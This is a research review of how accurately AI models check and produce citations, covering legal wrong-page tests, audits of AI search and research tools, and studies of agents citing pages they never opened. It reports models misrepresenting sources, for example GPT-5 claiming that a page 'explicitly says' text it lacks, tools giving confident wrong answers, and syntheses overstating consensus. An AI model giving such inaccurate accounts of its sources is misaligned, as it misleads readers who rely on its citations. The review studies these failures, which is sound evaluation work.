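| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 67.7% | 11.0% | 13.7% |

GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages with the original prompt, but it also flagged a third of the valid citations. A common measure that combines the two rates is

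d′ = z(share of wrong pages flagged) − z(share of valid citations flagged),

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. A d′ of 0 means that the model can't tell the two groups apart. GPT-4o's is only 0.66, compared with 1.33 for GPT-5 and 1.39 for Claude Opus 4.6. Verma points out that Opus caught fewer wrong pages than two smaller Claude models, but their values are 1.08 and 1.28. Opus was more reluctant to flag citations, not worse at telling them apart.

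The stricter prompt raised d′ in 12 of the 14 configurations, though usually not by much, so Verma's conclusion that it makes models "more skeptical overall, not more selective" is a little too harsh. GPT-5 rose from 1.33 to 1.45, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 1.41 to 1.12. These values are approximate, because the false-alarm rate appears to cover all valid citations, including those without a pinpoint page. Extended reasoning had a clearer benefit. With it, the share of wrong pages that GPT-5.4 caught rose by 11 points, and its false alarms fell slightly.

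What the stricter prompt costs in practice depends on how common wrong pages are. If a share p of citations have the wrong page, the number of extra false alarms for each extra error caught is

(rise in false-alarm rate / rise in share caught) × (1 − p)/p.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 citations have the wrong page. With the original prompt, GPT-5 would catch 28 of them and flag 110 valid citations. With the stricter prompt, it would catch 34 and flag 161 valid ones, which is about eight more false alarms for each extra error caught. That ratio is about 1.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 25 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If half of all citations had the wrong page, GPT-5's ratio would be only 0.4.

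The prompt helped more with briefs. GPT-5 caught 91% of wrong pages with it, up from 77%, but its false alarm rate rose from 14.4% to 22.5%. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning caught 89%, up from 82%, and its false alarm rate rose from 14.4% to 21.1%.

### Quotations that weren't on the page

One passage quoted a 1993 opinion about a casino company for the principle that a court must read statements in context. The quotation is on page 364. Verma changed the citation to page 371, which discusses competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the altered citation and wrote that the case "explicitly says" something similar, then gave a sentence that isn't on page 371. GPT-5 offered this kind of explanation in about two thirds of its misses.

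Most of the hard examples included a quotation. When GPT-5 missed one of these, the quoted words were absent from the supplied page 92% of the time, so a simple text search would have exposed nearly all of these misses. In the other 8%, the quotation was on the supplied page, so some of those citations may have been valid. The 92% is not GPT-5's miss rate for absent quotations. Changing the page nearly always removes the quotation, so the share is probably similar among the wrong pages that GPT-5 caught.

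Verma attributes the misses to topical matching, in which the model accepts a page because it concerns the right subject. Memory could also contribute. In another example, GPT-5 wrote that the page included the phrase "in any particular manner or with artistic refinement", which comes from the cited opinion, *SEC v. Chenery*, but not from the page GPT-5 had received. GPT-5 may have remembered the opinion or copied words from the passage. Repeating the test with opinions published after a model's training cutoff would rule out memory of the case but not topical matching.

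Some of the misses may not be real errors, because a court can state the same rule on several pages. Three legal analysts checked 23 citations from each collection and agreed with the expected labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. If one in ten of the new pages still supported the claim, a perfect checker would score 90%, still far above any model's score on opinions.

### When the judge accepts the right topic

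If a model judge tends to accept on-topic sources, its errors depend on how the system being measured fails. Let s be the true share of citations that support their claims, R the share of bad citations the judge catches, and F the share of good ones it wrongly rejects. The judge will report a support rate of

s(1 − F) + (1 − s)(1 − R).

Suppose GPT-5 judges citations from two search tools as accurately as Verma found it did on court opinions. For the first tool, 70% of citations support their claims and the rest are to unrelated sources, of which GPT-5 catches 99.6%. For the second, only 60% support their claims, but the rest are on topic, and GPT-5 catches 55.5% of those. GPT-5 would report that 62% of the first tool's citations support their claims and 71% of the second's, ranking the worse tool higher.

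In the TREC evaluation by Thakur and colleagues, GPT-4o labeled 18% of 6,742 pairs of sentences and passages "no support", while human assessors gave that label to 35%. GPT-4o sometimes chose "partial support" when the passage only had a similar theme. But the assessors also made mistakes, such as overlooking support in the middle of a passage. A different person who rechecked a sample of the disagreements agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31%. Another model, Llama 3.1, tended to agree with GPT-4o, so two model judges that agree may just share an error.

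Agreement between model judges and human experts varies between studies. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, found that experts and a model judge agreed 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support, and 75% on whether a given citation supported it. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.82 between a model and an expert on citations in Chinese legal reports, but that figure also covers whether the cited source exists, which is easier to judge. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), an audit of search-based models, reports 0.79 to 0.88 for its judge.

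A judge can agree with experts on most sources and still misjudge many of the on-topic ones. If such sources make up 10% of a sample and the judge gets half of them wrong but everything else right, it will agree with experts 95% of the time. Researchers who validate a judge should therefore include cases like Verma's and report those results separately.

### Matching quotations exactly

A program can check whether a quotation is in a source without judging its meaning. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, built a system that answers medical questions from four clinical guidelines. Its prompt required a citation for every claim, with a short quotation copied from the cited section. A program then searched that section for the quotation, allowing for differences in capitalization, symbols and formatting, and for an ellipsis in the middle. Finally, a model given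 only the question, the claim and the quotation judged whether the quotation supported the whole claim.

The researchers tested 14 models on 222 questions. The last column below shows the share of claims that were fully supported after the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations.

| Model | Claims with a verified quotation | Claims the quotation fully supports | After a search for better quotations |
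|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Claude Opus 5 copied accurately but often quoted too little. Its quotations at least partly supported 97.7% of its claims. A partly supporting quotation might recommend a drug when the claim also gives a dose. The guidelines usually supported the rest of the claim, so the low score mostly reflects which words Opus chose to quote. The 97.7% figure may be too high if this judge, like GPT-4o, counts a similar theme as partial support, though the judge agreed well with human reviewers (a kappa of 0.81 to 0.86).

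Exact matching would have caught most of GPT-5's misses on quoted passages, but it can't check a paraphrase. Lawyers can also avoid it by deleting the quotation marks. An order published by the Delaware Courts (2026) describes a brief that a lawyer had revised with a generative AI tool. The lawyer later filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks around wrong statements of law, so a quotation checker would not have flagged them. According to Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Addresses AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026), the corrected brief left the inaccurate descriptions of the cited cases in place.

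A genuine quotation can also mislead if it comes from a dissent or from the court's summary of the losing side's argument. Strict matching wrongly flags quotations that a lawyer has properly altered with brackets or that run onto the next page.

When a citation gives the wrong page of the right case, the best remedy is to find the right page. *AtomCite* (2026) describes a system that makes this kind of repair in long documents outside law. It splits an answer into claims, checks each one against the text and image of the cited page, and corrects citations that fail the check.

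### Are wrong pages a realistic error?

Verma doesn't claim that his changes mirror the errors models make when they draft legal documents. Records of court cases suggest that other errors attract more attention. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a database of court decisions about AI errors. For *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in which lawyers used ChatGPT, he counts ten fabricated cases, seven misrepresented ones and one false quotation. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) reports that fabricated citations were the most common type of error through December 2025. Pfefferkorn's description of the database doesn't list wrong pages as a category. They may still be common, since a judge who finds invented cases has little reason to mention a wrong page number.

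Liu, Stammbach and Henderson list wrong pages among AI citation errors, but in the court case they give as an example, the lawyer cited no page at all. Lawyers were citing wrong pages before language models came into use. The researchers found 17 errors in briefs from that time, and two were wrong pages, one of them off by a single page. They would have missed other wrong pages because they looked only at alleged errors in case names, quotations and the existence of cases.

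They also tested an agent running on GPT-5 that had to look up the cases itself. It caught every invented case, 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misrepresented cases, but only 52.8% of wrong pages. The last figure is close to Verma's 55.5%, but the reasons differ. The agent often couldn't tell where a page began because free legal databases lack many of the page numbers, whereas Verma supplied the page.

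A citation to the wrong page does less harm than a misrepresented case, because a reader can still find the support elsewhere in the opinion. Misrepresented cases may also be easier to detect. In a small additional test, Verma replaced the right case with one that it had criticized or had distinguished, which means explaining why the earlier case didn't apply. GPT-5 caught 73% of the criticized cases and 91% of the distinguished ones. Every model caught a larger share of these errors than of wrong pages in court opinions, although Verma suggests that they may be harder to detect. The test had at most 37 examples of each kind, and some models also rejected many valid citations.

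Misrepresentations that models write themselves could be harder to catch than any of these replacements. Verma's claims came from real legal documents, where they were written about a different page or case, while a model that misdescribes a case can fit its claim to that case's facts and wording. To measure this, experts would have to check the citations in documents drafted by models, then test whether a model judge finds the same errors.

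## Audits of AI search and research tools

Several groups have checked the citations that AI tools generated in answers and reports on realistic questions. A citation can fail because its source doesn't exist or won't open, is about something else, or is on topic but doesn't support the claim. The same tool can have very different rates of each type of failure. Most of the audits used a model to judge the citations, and such models sometimes accept a page merely because it is on the right subject.

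In Liu, Zhang and Liang's 2023 audit of generative search engines, human raters found that citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences in the answers. This measure, citation recall, counts a sentence without a citation as a failure. In 2025, Wu and colleagues automated the check for medical answers with SourceCheckup. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the SourceCheckup study, 50% to 90% of responses, depending on the model, contained something that the cited sources didn't support. With GPT-4o and web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support.

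Three audits from 2026 are more detailed. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) scored 14 models on working links, relevance and factual accuracy. *Verified Misguidance* covered ten commercial models with built-in web search. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) checked citations to biomedical papers and clinical trials. A smaller audit in *BizSage* (2026) looked at literature surveys written by research agents. A dash in the table means there is no comparable figure.

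| Audit | Systems | Unit counted | Judge | Exists or opens | On topic | Supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2023 | generative search engines | sentence | people | – | – | 51.5% fully |
| SourceCheckup, 2025 | GPT-4o with search | statement | automated | – | – | about 70% |
| Onweller and colleagues, May 2026 | 11 commercial models | sentence and link | a model | 94–100% | 81–96% | 39–77% |
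| *Verified Misguidance*, May 2026 | 10 commercial models | citation | GPT-4o mini | about 94% | – | 61.2% fully |
| Jeong, June 2026 | 3 open-weight models | citation | GLM-5.1 | 99.3% | – | 37.4% fully, 46.7% partly |
| *BizSage*, September 2026 | InternAgent-1.5 | reference | database and people | all but 5 references | about 60% | – |

*BizSage* looked up every reference in 20 surveys per system and checked by hand those it couldn't match. The paper's own system invented none of its 894 references, and InternAgent-1.5 invented five. But about 40% of InternAgent-1.5's real references came from unrelated fields, a problem that a check for invented references would miss.

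### Working links and unsupported sentences

Onweller and colleagues had each model search the web and write a report with links. A program split the reports into sentences and paired each sentence with its links. A model then checked whether the linked page was on the same topic as the sentence, and whether it backed the sentence's facts, numbers and dates. The researchers call the second check factual accuracy, but it measures support, so a true statement scores 0 if the cited page doesn't contain it.

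The table shows seven of the 14 models. The last column is the support rate divided by the relevance rate, assuming that every supporting page is also on topic.

| Model | Link works | On topic | Supports the sentence | Share of on-topic citations that support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% | 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% | 64% |
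| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% | 60% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% | 45% |
| Pixtral Large | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% | 79% |

Among the 14 models, how often a model's citations are relevant is a poor guide to how often they support its claims. GPT-5.4 ranked second on relevance but tenth on support. Pixtral Large has the smallest gap between the two rates, but only because it cites so many off-topic pages.

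Some of these figures rest on few reports. The paper mentions 130 queries, but each model may have been tested on only 30, because the share of queries on which each produced a cited report is always a multiple of one thirtieth. Testing on 130 queries wouldn't produce that pattern. Pixtral Large succeeded on 16.7% of queries, so its figures may come from only five reports.

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls, such as searches, two agents could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's support rate fell from 78.6% to 16.7% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80.0% to 57.9%. Relevance stayed above 92% for both. The researchers attribute the drop in support to information overload. Another possibility is that agents with more material write longer reports with more specific claims, which are harder to support.

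The starting points are also uncertain, because the results don't include citation counts. A rate of 78.6% could come from 11 supported citations out of 14, and with a sample that small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 52% to 92%. Even the low end is far above 16.7%, so GPT-5.4's decline is probably real.

### Choosing a suitable source and representing it correctly

The questions in *Verified Misguidance* come from 28 Stack Exchange communities, where people answer each other's questions on subjects such as law, medicine and cooking. The researchers sent 11,200 question titles to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity in March and April 2026. The 112,000 responses contained 1,271,046 citations, and the researchers could retrieve and judge 761,495 of them.

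Each citation was scored on three dimensions. Alignment is whether the page's purpose suits the question, so a sales page fails for a factual question (5.1% of citations failed). Suitability is whether that kind of publisher is credible on the page's subject, so a personal blog about medicine fails (27.1% failed). Fidelity is whether the page supports the sentence that cites it (30.6% failed).

None of these measures whether a source is on topic. A government page about taxes would get the top suitability score even if a model cited it for a question about fish oil. We therefore can't tell from the audit how many of the unsupported sentences cite a page on the right subject.

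On fidelity, most cited pages either fully supported the claim or didn't support it at all. The judge found full support for 61.2% of citations and labeled 24.5% "fabricated", meaning that the page didn't contain the claim. In another 6.1%, the claim came from a part of the page about something else. These last two groups make up the 30.6% that failed. The researchers counted citations as passes when the claim exaggerated the page (7.1%) or the page argued the opposite (1.1%).

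A claim labeled "fabricated" can still be true. In one example, a model correctly described the layers of an image-recognition network but cited a tutorial that doesn't mention them.

In another example, the citation may be valid. GPT-5 wrote that about 99.4% of people infected with Covid-19 did not die, and cited a page from the CDC, the US public health agency. The researchers searched the page for "99.4%" and three phrases from the sentence, found none of them, and presented the claim as fabricated. But the page estimates 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths, so 0.6% died and 99.4% did not. By the test that Rashkin and colleagues proposed, the page supports that figure, just as a birth date supports an age, but a search for matching words doesn't detect this kind of support.

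OpenAI's models had the lowest rate of unsuitable sources (11.7%) and the highest rate of fidelity failures (43.8%), while the rates for Anthropic's models were 31.3% and 12.9%. The researchers describe this as a trade-off, and the pattern holds across the other providers, although the study covered only five providers in total. *DailyReport* (2026), a benchmark of everyday search tasks, also scores references separately from their consistency with the claims. Agents fell short on both, particularly on reference accuracy.

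The researchers also report that the provider explains 88% to 96% of the variance in citation quality, but this is the variance between the ten models' averages. Among individual citations, the provider explains only about 7% of the variance in fidelity and about 4% in suitability, according to the paper's sums of squares.

A low failure rate can still affect most answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on fidelity in 13.1% of its citations, but its answers had 12.7 judged citations on average, and 62.9% of them contained at least one such failure. If failures were independent and every answer had the average number of citations, the share would be

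1 − (1 − 0.131)^12.7 ≈ 83%.

The lower observed figure suggests that failures cluster in certain answers, though variation in the number of citations per answer would also lower it. This is why audits that count whole responses, as SourceCheckup did for its 50–90% figure, find problems in so many of them.

### Real papers that don't back the claim

Jeong gave three open-weight models unsolved biomedical questions and access to ten research databases. The questions had no settled answers, so the models had no expected source to reproduce. The models cited papers and trials by identifier, and only about 35 of the 4,863 identifiers didn't exist.

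GLM-5.1, one of the three models, then used each source's title and abstract to judge whether the real citations supported their claims. Claude Opus 4.7 repeated the judgments. The last two columns show how often each judge found no support.

| Model that cited | Real citations | Full support | Partial support | No support (GLM-5.1) | No support (Opus 4.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 41.2% | 45.8% | 13.1% | 7.6% |
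| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 29.8% | 49.9% | 20.2% | 13.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 4.1% | 39.2% | 56.7% | 64.9% |
| All | 4,649 | 37.4% | 46.7% | 15.9% | 10.6% |

By either judge, the overall rate of unsupported citations is somewhat above the 8% that reviewers found in medical articles by human authors. Jeong also tested newer commercial models, including GPT-5.5, on the same benchmark, but audited citations only from these three.

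Jeong calls the unsupported citations "wrong-paper" citations. In one, a model gave a roughly correct figure for the effectiveness of a Covid-19 vaccine and named the right trial, but the identifier it gave belonged to an eye study that doesn't mention a vaccine. A system that matched words or topics wouldn't have picked that study, so the model probably got the identifier wrong. Other wrong-paper citations lead to papers on the right subject. Jeong doesn't report how many of each kind there are, so the 15.9% is not a rate of off-topic citations.

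Reference answers that a language model wrote for the benchmark were much worse. Nearly all the papers they cited exist, but about 74% of roughly 360 citations didn't support the claim, and a second judge found almost the same rate in a sample. Jeong therefore scored the models against checklists rather than the sources in these answers.

### Tracing an excerpt and searching a known literature

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, reports a test of eight AI search tools by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The researchers gave the tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Matching words should have been enough for this task, because the researchers used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original in its first three results.

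The tools often gave wrong or speculative answers instead of declining to answer, and the paid versions confidently gave wrong answers more often than the free ones. Several tools also invented links or cited copies of an article on other sites. A copy supports a claim as well as the original does, so an audit of support would count the citation as correct even though it credits the wrong publisher. All eight tools have since been updated many times.

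The November 2026 test by Al Kalbani and colleagues included the newest models in any of these audits, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, though better public models are already available. It used a published review of 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. The human reviewers had judged that 18 discuss the plume substantially and 84 mention it in passing.

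Five tools searched for these articles. Every article they named exists, but the best tool found only 42 of the 102, and all five together found 57. The tools missed many of the articles because they lacked access to them. After the researchers logged in to a university library, OpenAI's coding agent Codex found 82 articles, up from 42, and Anthropic's Claude Code found 79, up from 15. A tool may therefore cite a weak source because it couldn't open a better one.

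Three tools then classified all 102 articles. All three correctly identified the 18 substantial ones, but Codex also labeled 79% of the passing mentions as substantial, Google's NotebookLM 77%, and Claude Code 40%. Codex and Claude Code copied every quotation exactly, so their mistakes were in judging how an article used the term. The tools may have relied too much on the term's presence, or may have applied a looser standard for "substantial" than the reviewers did.

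The three tools also wrote syntheses of the literature. Two experts found them largely accurate, but all three overstated how much researchers agree, and one reported "absolute consensus". One synthesis also described the plume as warm and moist, although the paper that first described it called the air warm and dry. Checking whether sources support the claim would not catch this error, because several of the articles make the same mistake.

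### Why the rates differ

Five models appear in both large audits of web citations. For *Verified Misguidance*, the table shows the share of citations that did not fail on fidelity.

| Model | Onweller and colleagues | *Verified Misguidance* |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.7% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.5% | 66.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.2% | 70.0% |
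| GPT-5 Mini | 38.9% | 55.2% |

The two audits rank the models almost identically, but the rates in the second column are 16 to 28 points higher. Comparisons between models within an audit therefore seem more trustworthy than the rates themselves.

Part of the difference comes from how each audit treats partial support. *Verified Misguidance* passes exaggerated and contradicted claims, which make up about 8% of its citations. The effect is larger in Jeong's audit, where the support rate is 37% counting only full support and 84% including partial support.

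The way an audit divides text into claims also has a large effect on its results. If a source has a 90% chance of supporting each fact in a three-fact sentence, independently of the others, it supports all three only 73% of the time (0.9³). An audit that scored the facts separately would report 90%.

Onweller and colleagues also apply a link at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. If a passage has four sentences and the link is meant for only the last, their method pairs the link with all four, and the first three pairs may fail. They also judge each page alone. When two pages support a sentence only together, a strict check of each page would fail both citations, while Liu, Zhang and Liang would count both as correct.

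*Verified Misguidance* extracts claims differently for different providers, which makes comparisons between them less certain. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, it takes the last two sentences before a citation marker, though the marker may apply to only one of them. For Anthropic, it uses the "cited_text" field that comes with each citation. In the paper's worked example from Claude Haiku, this text matches the cited page almost word for word. If the field usually holds a quotation from the page instead of Claude's own sentence, the judge was usually comparing the source with itself. This can't fully explain Claude's lead, because the Claude models also do well in Onweller's audit, which takes its sentences from the reports.

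Extraction can also go wrong. A software error initially reduced about 11% of the claims in Jeong's study to fragments of references, which the judge tended to mark as unsupported. Jeong corrected the error before calculating the final rates.

When a cited page won't open, it is hard to check whether the source exists or supports the claim. *Verified Misguidance* couldn't retrieve the pages behind 36.8% of citations, but many of these pages would open for a human reader. Blocked crawlers and pages that need a full browser accounted for about half of the failures, and PDFs and office files for another quarter. The paper classified only 6% of all citations as never reachable, ranging from 2.1% for Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro to 15.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini supplies redirect links, so some of its failures may come from the redirect rather than the page. Jeong's first check similarly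 counted temporary server refusals as missing papers, which overstated the number of invented identifiers more than tenfold.

*Verified Misguidance* calls its failure rates lower bounds because blocked pages are often forums and blogs. That is plausible for suitability, but the missing PDFs are often official or research documents, and leaving those out tends to raise the measured failure rate. For fidelity, there is no good reason to expect the measured rate to be either too low or too high, since a forum post may fully support the sentence that cites it.

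A judge may also see only part of a page. Onweller's judge saw only the first 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words, when assessing relevance. The paper gives no limit for the support check, but if the same limit applied, the judge would have missed any evidence further down. Jeong's judges saw only abstracts. That doesn't seem to have inflated the wrong-paper rate, since a check of 149 citations against full texts found a rate of 16.1%.

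The choice of judge model affected the share of citations rated as full support more than the share rated as wrong papers. Opus 4.7 rated about 28% of Jeong's citations as partial support, leaving about 60% with full support, while GLM-5.1 rated 46.7% as partial and 37.4% as full. A person without medical training checked 50 citations, chosen to include many that the models had rejected or disagreed about, and found 6 unsupported, compared with 11 for Opus 4.7 and 18 for GLM-5.1. Either the models were too strict, or the human reader accepted some papers because they were on the right topic. Jeong notes that only medical experts could settle this.

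Support rates also depend on the task. In Onweller's audit of open-ended web research, GPT-5.4 had a support rate of 47.7%. In the test by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.4 worked from clinical guidelines, which fully supported 92.7% of its claims.

### What the gap between relevance and support shows

In Onweller's results, all 14 models cite relevant pages more often than pages that support the claim, by 13.5 to 48.5 percentage points. A reader therefore learns little about support by checking only whether a cited page is on topic. For GPT-5.4, 52.3% of citations fail the support check but only 6.3% are off topic, so checking the topic alone would catch about one in eight bad citations.

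A high relevance rate is weak evidence that the tools choose pages by topic and ignore support, because their search has already removed most off-topic pages. Suppose a search returns ten pages on the right subject, two of which support the claim. A tool that cited one at random would score 100% on relevance and 20% on support, so a support rate of 48% would mean that the tool was choosing supporting pages much more often than chance. If eight of the ten pages supported the claim, the same 48% would be worse than chance. None of these audits reports how many of the uncited search results would have supported the claim.

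A tool can also choose a good page and then write a claim the page doesn't support, for example by dropping a qualifier or adding a detail from memory or another page. The citation is then on topic but doesn't back the claim, just as if the tool had chosen the page by matching names.

In *Verified Misguidance*, Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro, which reasons before answering, failed on fidelity in 18.0% of its citations, compared with 34.1% for the ordinary Sonar. Their rates of unsuitable sources were nearly the same (31.5% and 30.0%), so the reasoning model seems to have used similar kinds of sources more carefully. But it also gave about half as many citations, and may have lowered its failure rate by leaving out the weakest ones. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of search from those of writing, because the providers don't disclose how their search works.

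To learn how a tool chooses which pages to cite, researchers would have to compare each cited page with the uncited pages from the same search. If the tool matches words, then among pages that don't support the claim, it should cite those that share more words with the claim. Jeong has saved shortened versions of the search results that six models received for 423 questions, which would be enough for a first attempt at this comparison.

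Such a comparison would show only a correlation, because pages that share more words with a claim may also rank higher in the results or be easier to read. Selvam and Ghosh avoid this problem by saving the pages from a search, identifying which ones contain the answer, and then asking the same question again with the documents presented differently. Because the evidence stays the same, any consistent change in the citations must come from the presentation.

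## Whether search agents read the pages they cite

A search tool usually gives an agent a list of titles, addresses and snippets (short extracts from each page). To see the rest of a page, the agent has to open it with a separate request. An agent that skips this step can still cite the page, and the citation may well be correct, but the agent has judged the page by its snippet.

### Testing agents on facts newer than their training

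To find out how often this happens, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 facts, including footballers' clubs, companies' quarterly revenues and clauses in drug labels. All had changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff reported by the developers of the models they tested. A model can't remember the current value of such a fact, so a correct answer probably came from the search. But models can guess some of the changes. GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, got 24 of 103 answers right without searching.

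Luna first answered using OpenAI's own live web search. Then, in a controlled condition, Luna and six configurations of open-weight models received the same ten results for each fact, whatever query they wrote, and could open any of the pages. If the page with the current value wasn't in the top ten, the researchers added it to rule out a failure to find it.

| Model | Opened no page | Cited a page that contradicts the answer | Correct on plain questions |
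|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, live search | 53.6% | 2.6% | 93.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9.9% | 1.0% | 91.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 13.4% | 1.8% | 94.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.6% | 3.6% | 92.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.9% | 3.7% | 95.4% |
| gemma-4-31b | 64.6% | 4.9% | 92.0% |
| gemma-4-31b with reasoning | 56.5% | 6.4% | 89.6% |
| qwen3-8b | 76.0% | 9.4% | 85.8% |

Walters and colleagues call the citations in the third column unfaithful, but in Wallat's terms they are incorrect. The test compares the page with the answer and doesn't establish where the answer came from.

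Luna skipped the pages five times as often with live search as in the controlled condition, so the model alone doesn't determine how often it skips them. The live tool returned an average of 23 results per search instead of ten, which gave Luna more snippets to answer from, but the two tools may differ in other ways.

Relying on snippets is often harmless. In the controlled runs, 6.4% of answers were outdated when the agent had opened no page, compared with 1.3% when it cited a page it had opened. Snippets contained the current value for about 90% of facts about company finances and people's deaths, but for only 8% of facts about drug labels. For sports, 72% of result lists had a snippet with the player's new club and 70% had one with the old club, so the agent often had to choose between them. When the open-weight models answered sports questions from snippets alone, 20.2% of their answers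 were outdated.

These comparisons pool several models, and the three configurations that skipped the most pages also had the highest rates of contradicted citations. Weaker models may both read less and make more mistakes, without the skipped reading causing the mistakes.

The outdated answers show most clearly how a matching source can be mistaken for a supporting one. When the researchers asked for sources, the cited page contradicted 27 of 33 outdated answers, compared with 6 of 694 current ones. Most of those 27 pages were presumably about the right person or company, but opening them would have revealed the error. A citation can also support an outdated answer. Luna named Alex Chriss as PayPal's CEO in August 2026, five months after his successor took over, and cited an old article on PayPal's own site without opening it.

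### Does opening the page help?

To test this directly, Walters and colleagues asked three models to check 50 claims that a player still belonged to his former club. The table shows how often each model accepted these outdated claims. The totals vary because the models sometimes returned nothing.

| What the model had | gemma-4-31b | gpt-oss-20b | qwen3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 25 of 50 | 5 of 30 | 1 of 50 |
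| The ten search results, with pages it could open | 14 of 50 | 11 of 47 | 16 of 49 |
| The player's Wikipedia page in the prompt | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 8 of 49 |

The first two models almost stopped making the mistake when they were given the page. Gemma had opened no page in any of its 14 failures with search. Qwen accepted far more outdated claims with search than without it, so an outdated answer isn't good evidence that a model answered from memory. Qwen may have taken the old club from a snippet. It may also have declined to judge without evidence, but answered from memory when search results made the question seem answerable.

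Some models answer incorrectly even with the page in the prompt. The researchers studied this with the logit lens, which converts a model's internal activity at each layer into scores for possible next words. In one test, the prompt stated that Anthony Gordon played for Newcastle United but also included his current Wikipedia page, which names Barcelona. When a model still gave the old club in cases like this, the page had usually raised the new club's score but lowered the old club's score too little. So a page can affect a model's internal processing without changing its answer. Because the prompt also named the old club, these failures don't show that memory overrode the page.

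Roh and Han (2026), in *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, tested a rule that an agent must open a passage after searching before it can answer. The program rejects any answer that breaks the rule and tells the agent to open a passage. The questions required facts from several passages. On one dataset, GPT-5 mini with minimal reasoning answered 617 of 1,000 questions without reading anything, and the rule raised its accuracy on those questions from 22.5% to 37.4%. On two other datasets, the gains on such questions were 14.9 and 19.9 points. But the agent skipped reading less often there, so the rule added only 3 to 9 points over all questions on the three datasets.

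The rule also gives the agent a second attempt, which could help by itself. When Roh and Han supplied the same text without requiring the agent to open it, they saw less than half of the gain. Much of the gain must therefore come from choosing what to read or from having another chance to answer. Roh and Han scored answers, not citations, so it is still unknown whether forced reading improves citations.

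An agent can also fail because it never retrieves the right page. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), 21 runs of Nemotron adopted a wrong answer that the prompt had hinted at, and none of them retrieved the page with the right evidence. Ten runs of Qwen3.5 also adopted the wrong answer. Eight of those had retrieved the page, but only three had opened it.

### Where the claims in ordinary answers come from

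Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, studied everyday use. They collected 171,264 conversations that 613 people had donated from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, with records of the searches where available. They also sent 1,000 prompts from the ChatGPT conversations to models from the same four companies. To find the support for each claim in a response, they used the following procedure:

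1. A model splits the whole response into claims that each state a single fact.
2. A judge model checks whether the page cited immediately after the claim entails it.
3. If it doesn't, the judge tries the other pages cited in the response.
4. If those fail too, the judge tries the pages that the search returned but the response didn't cite.

Each claim is counted only in the first group that supports it. The shares below are ranges across the platforms and both sets of responses. The second share is an upper limit, calculated by subtracting the other three from 100%, and the third excludes DeepSeek. The last four columns show how factual the claims in the donated conversations were, from 1 to 5.

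| Support for the claim | Share of claims | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page cited right after it | 30–46% | 3.47 | 3.92 | 4.40 | 4.17 |
| Another cited page | up to about 41% | 3.35 | 3.53 | 4.35 | 4.31 |
| Retrieved but uncited page | 14–53% | 3.33 | 3.64 | 4.26 | 4.16 |
| None of these | at least 15–20% | 2.84 | 3.31 | 3.40 | 3.92 |

A reader who follows only the nearest link will therefore find support for fewer than half of the claims. Some of the others are easy to check because the evidence is behind another link in the same response. If the response doesn't cite the only supporting page, the reader has to search again to find it.

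Amani and colleagues worry that agents use these uncited pages without crediting them. That may be happening, but a search that returns 40 pages will often include one that states a well-known fact the model could have stated without searching. The share also depends on how many pages a platform cites. In the donated conversations, Grok retrieved about 41 pages per response and cited 0.7 on average, leaving about 40 uncited pages that could match a claim.

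The judge worked from the text of the pages, while the agent may have seen only snippets. The judge can therefore count a claim as supported by a cited page because of a passage the agent never received. The method measures whether readers could verify a claim, but it can't detect whether the agent verified it.

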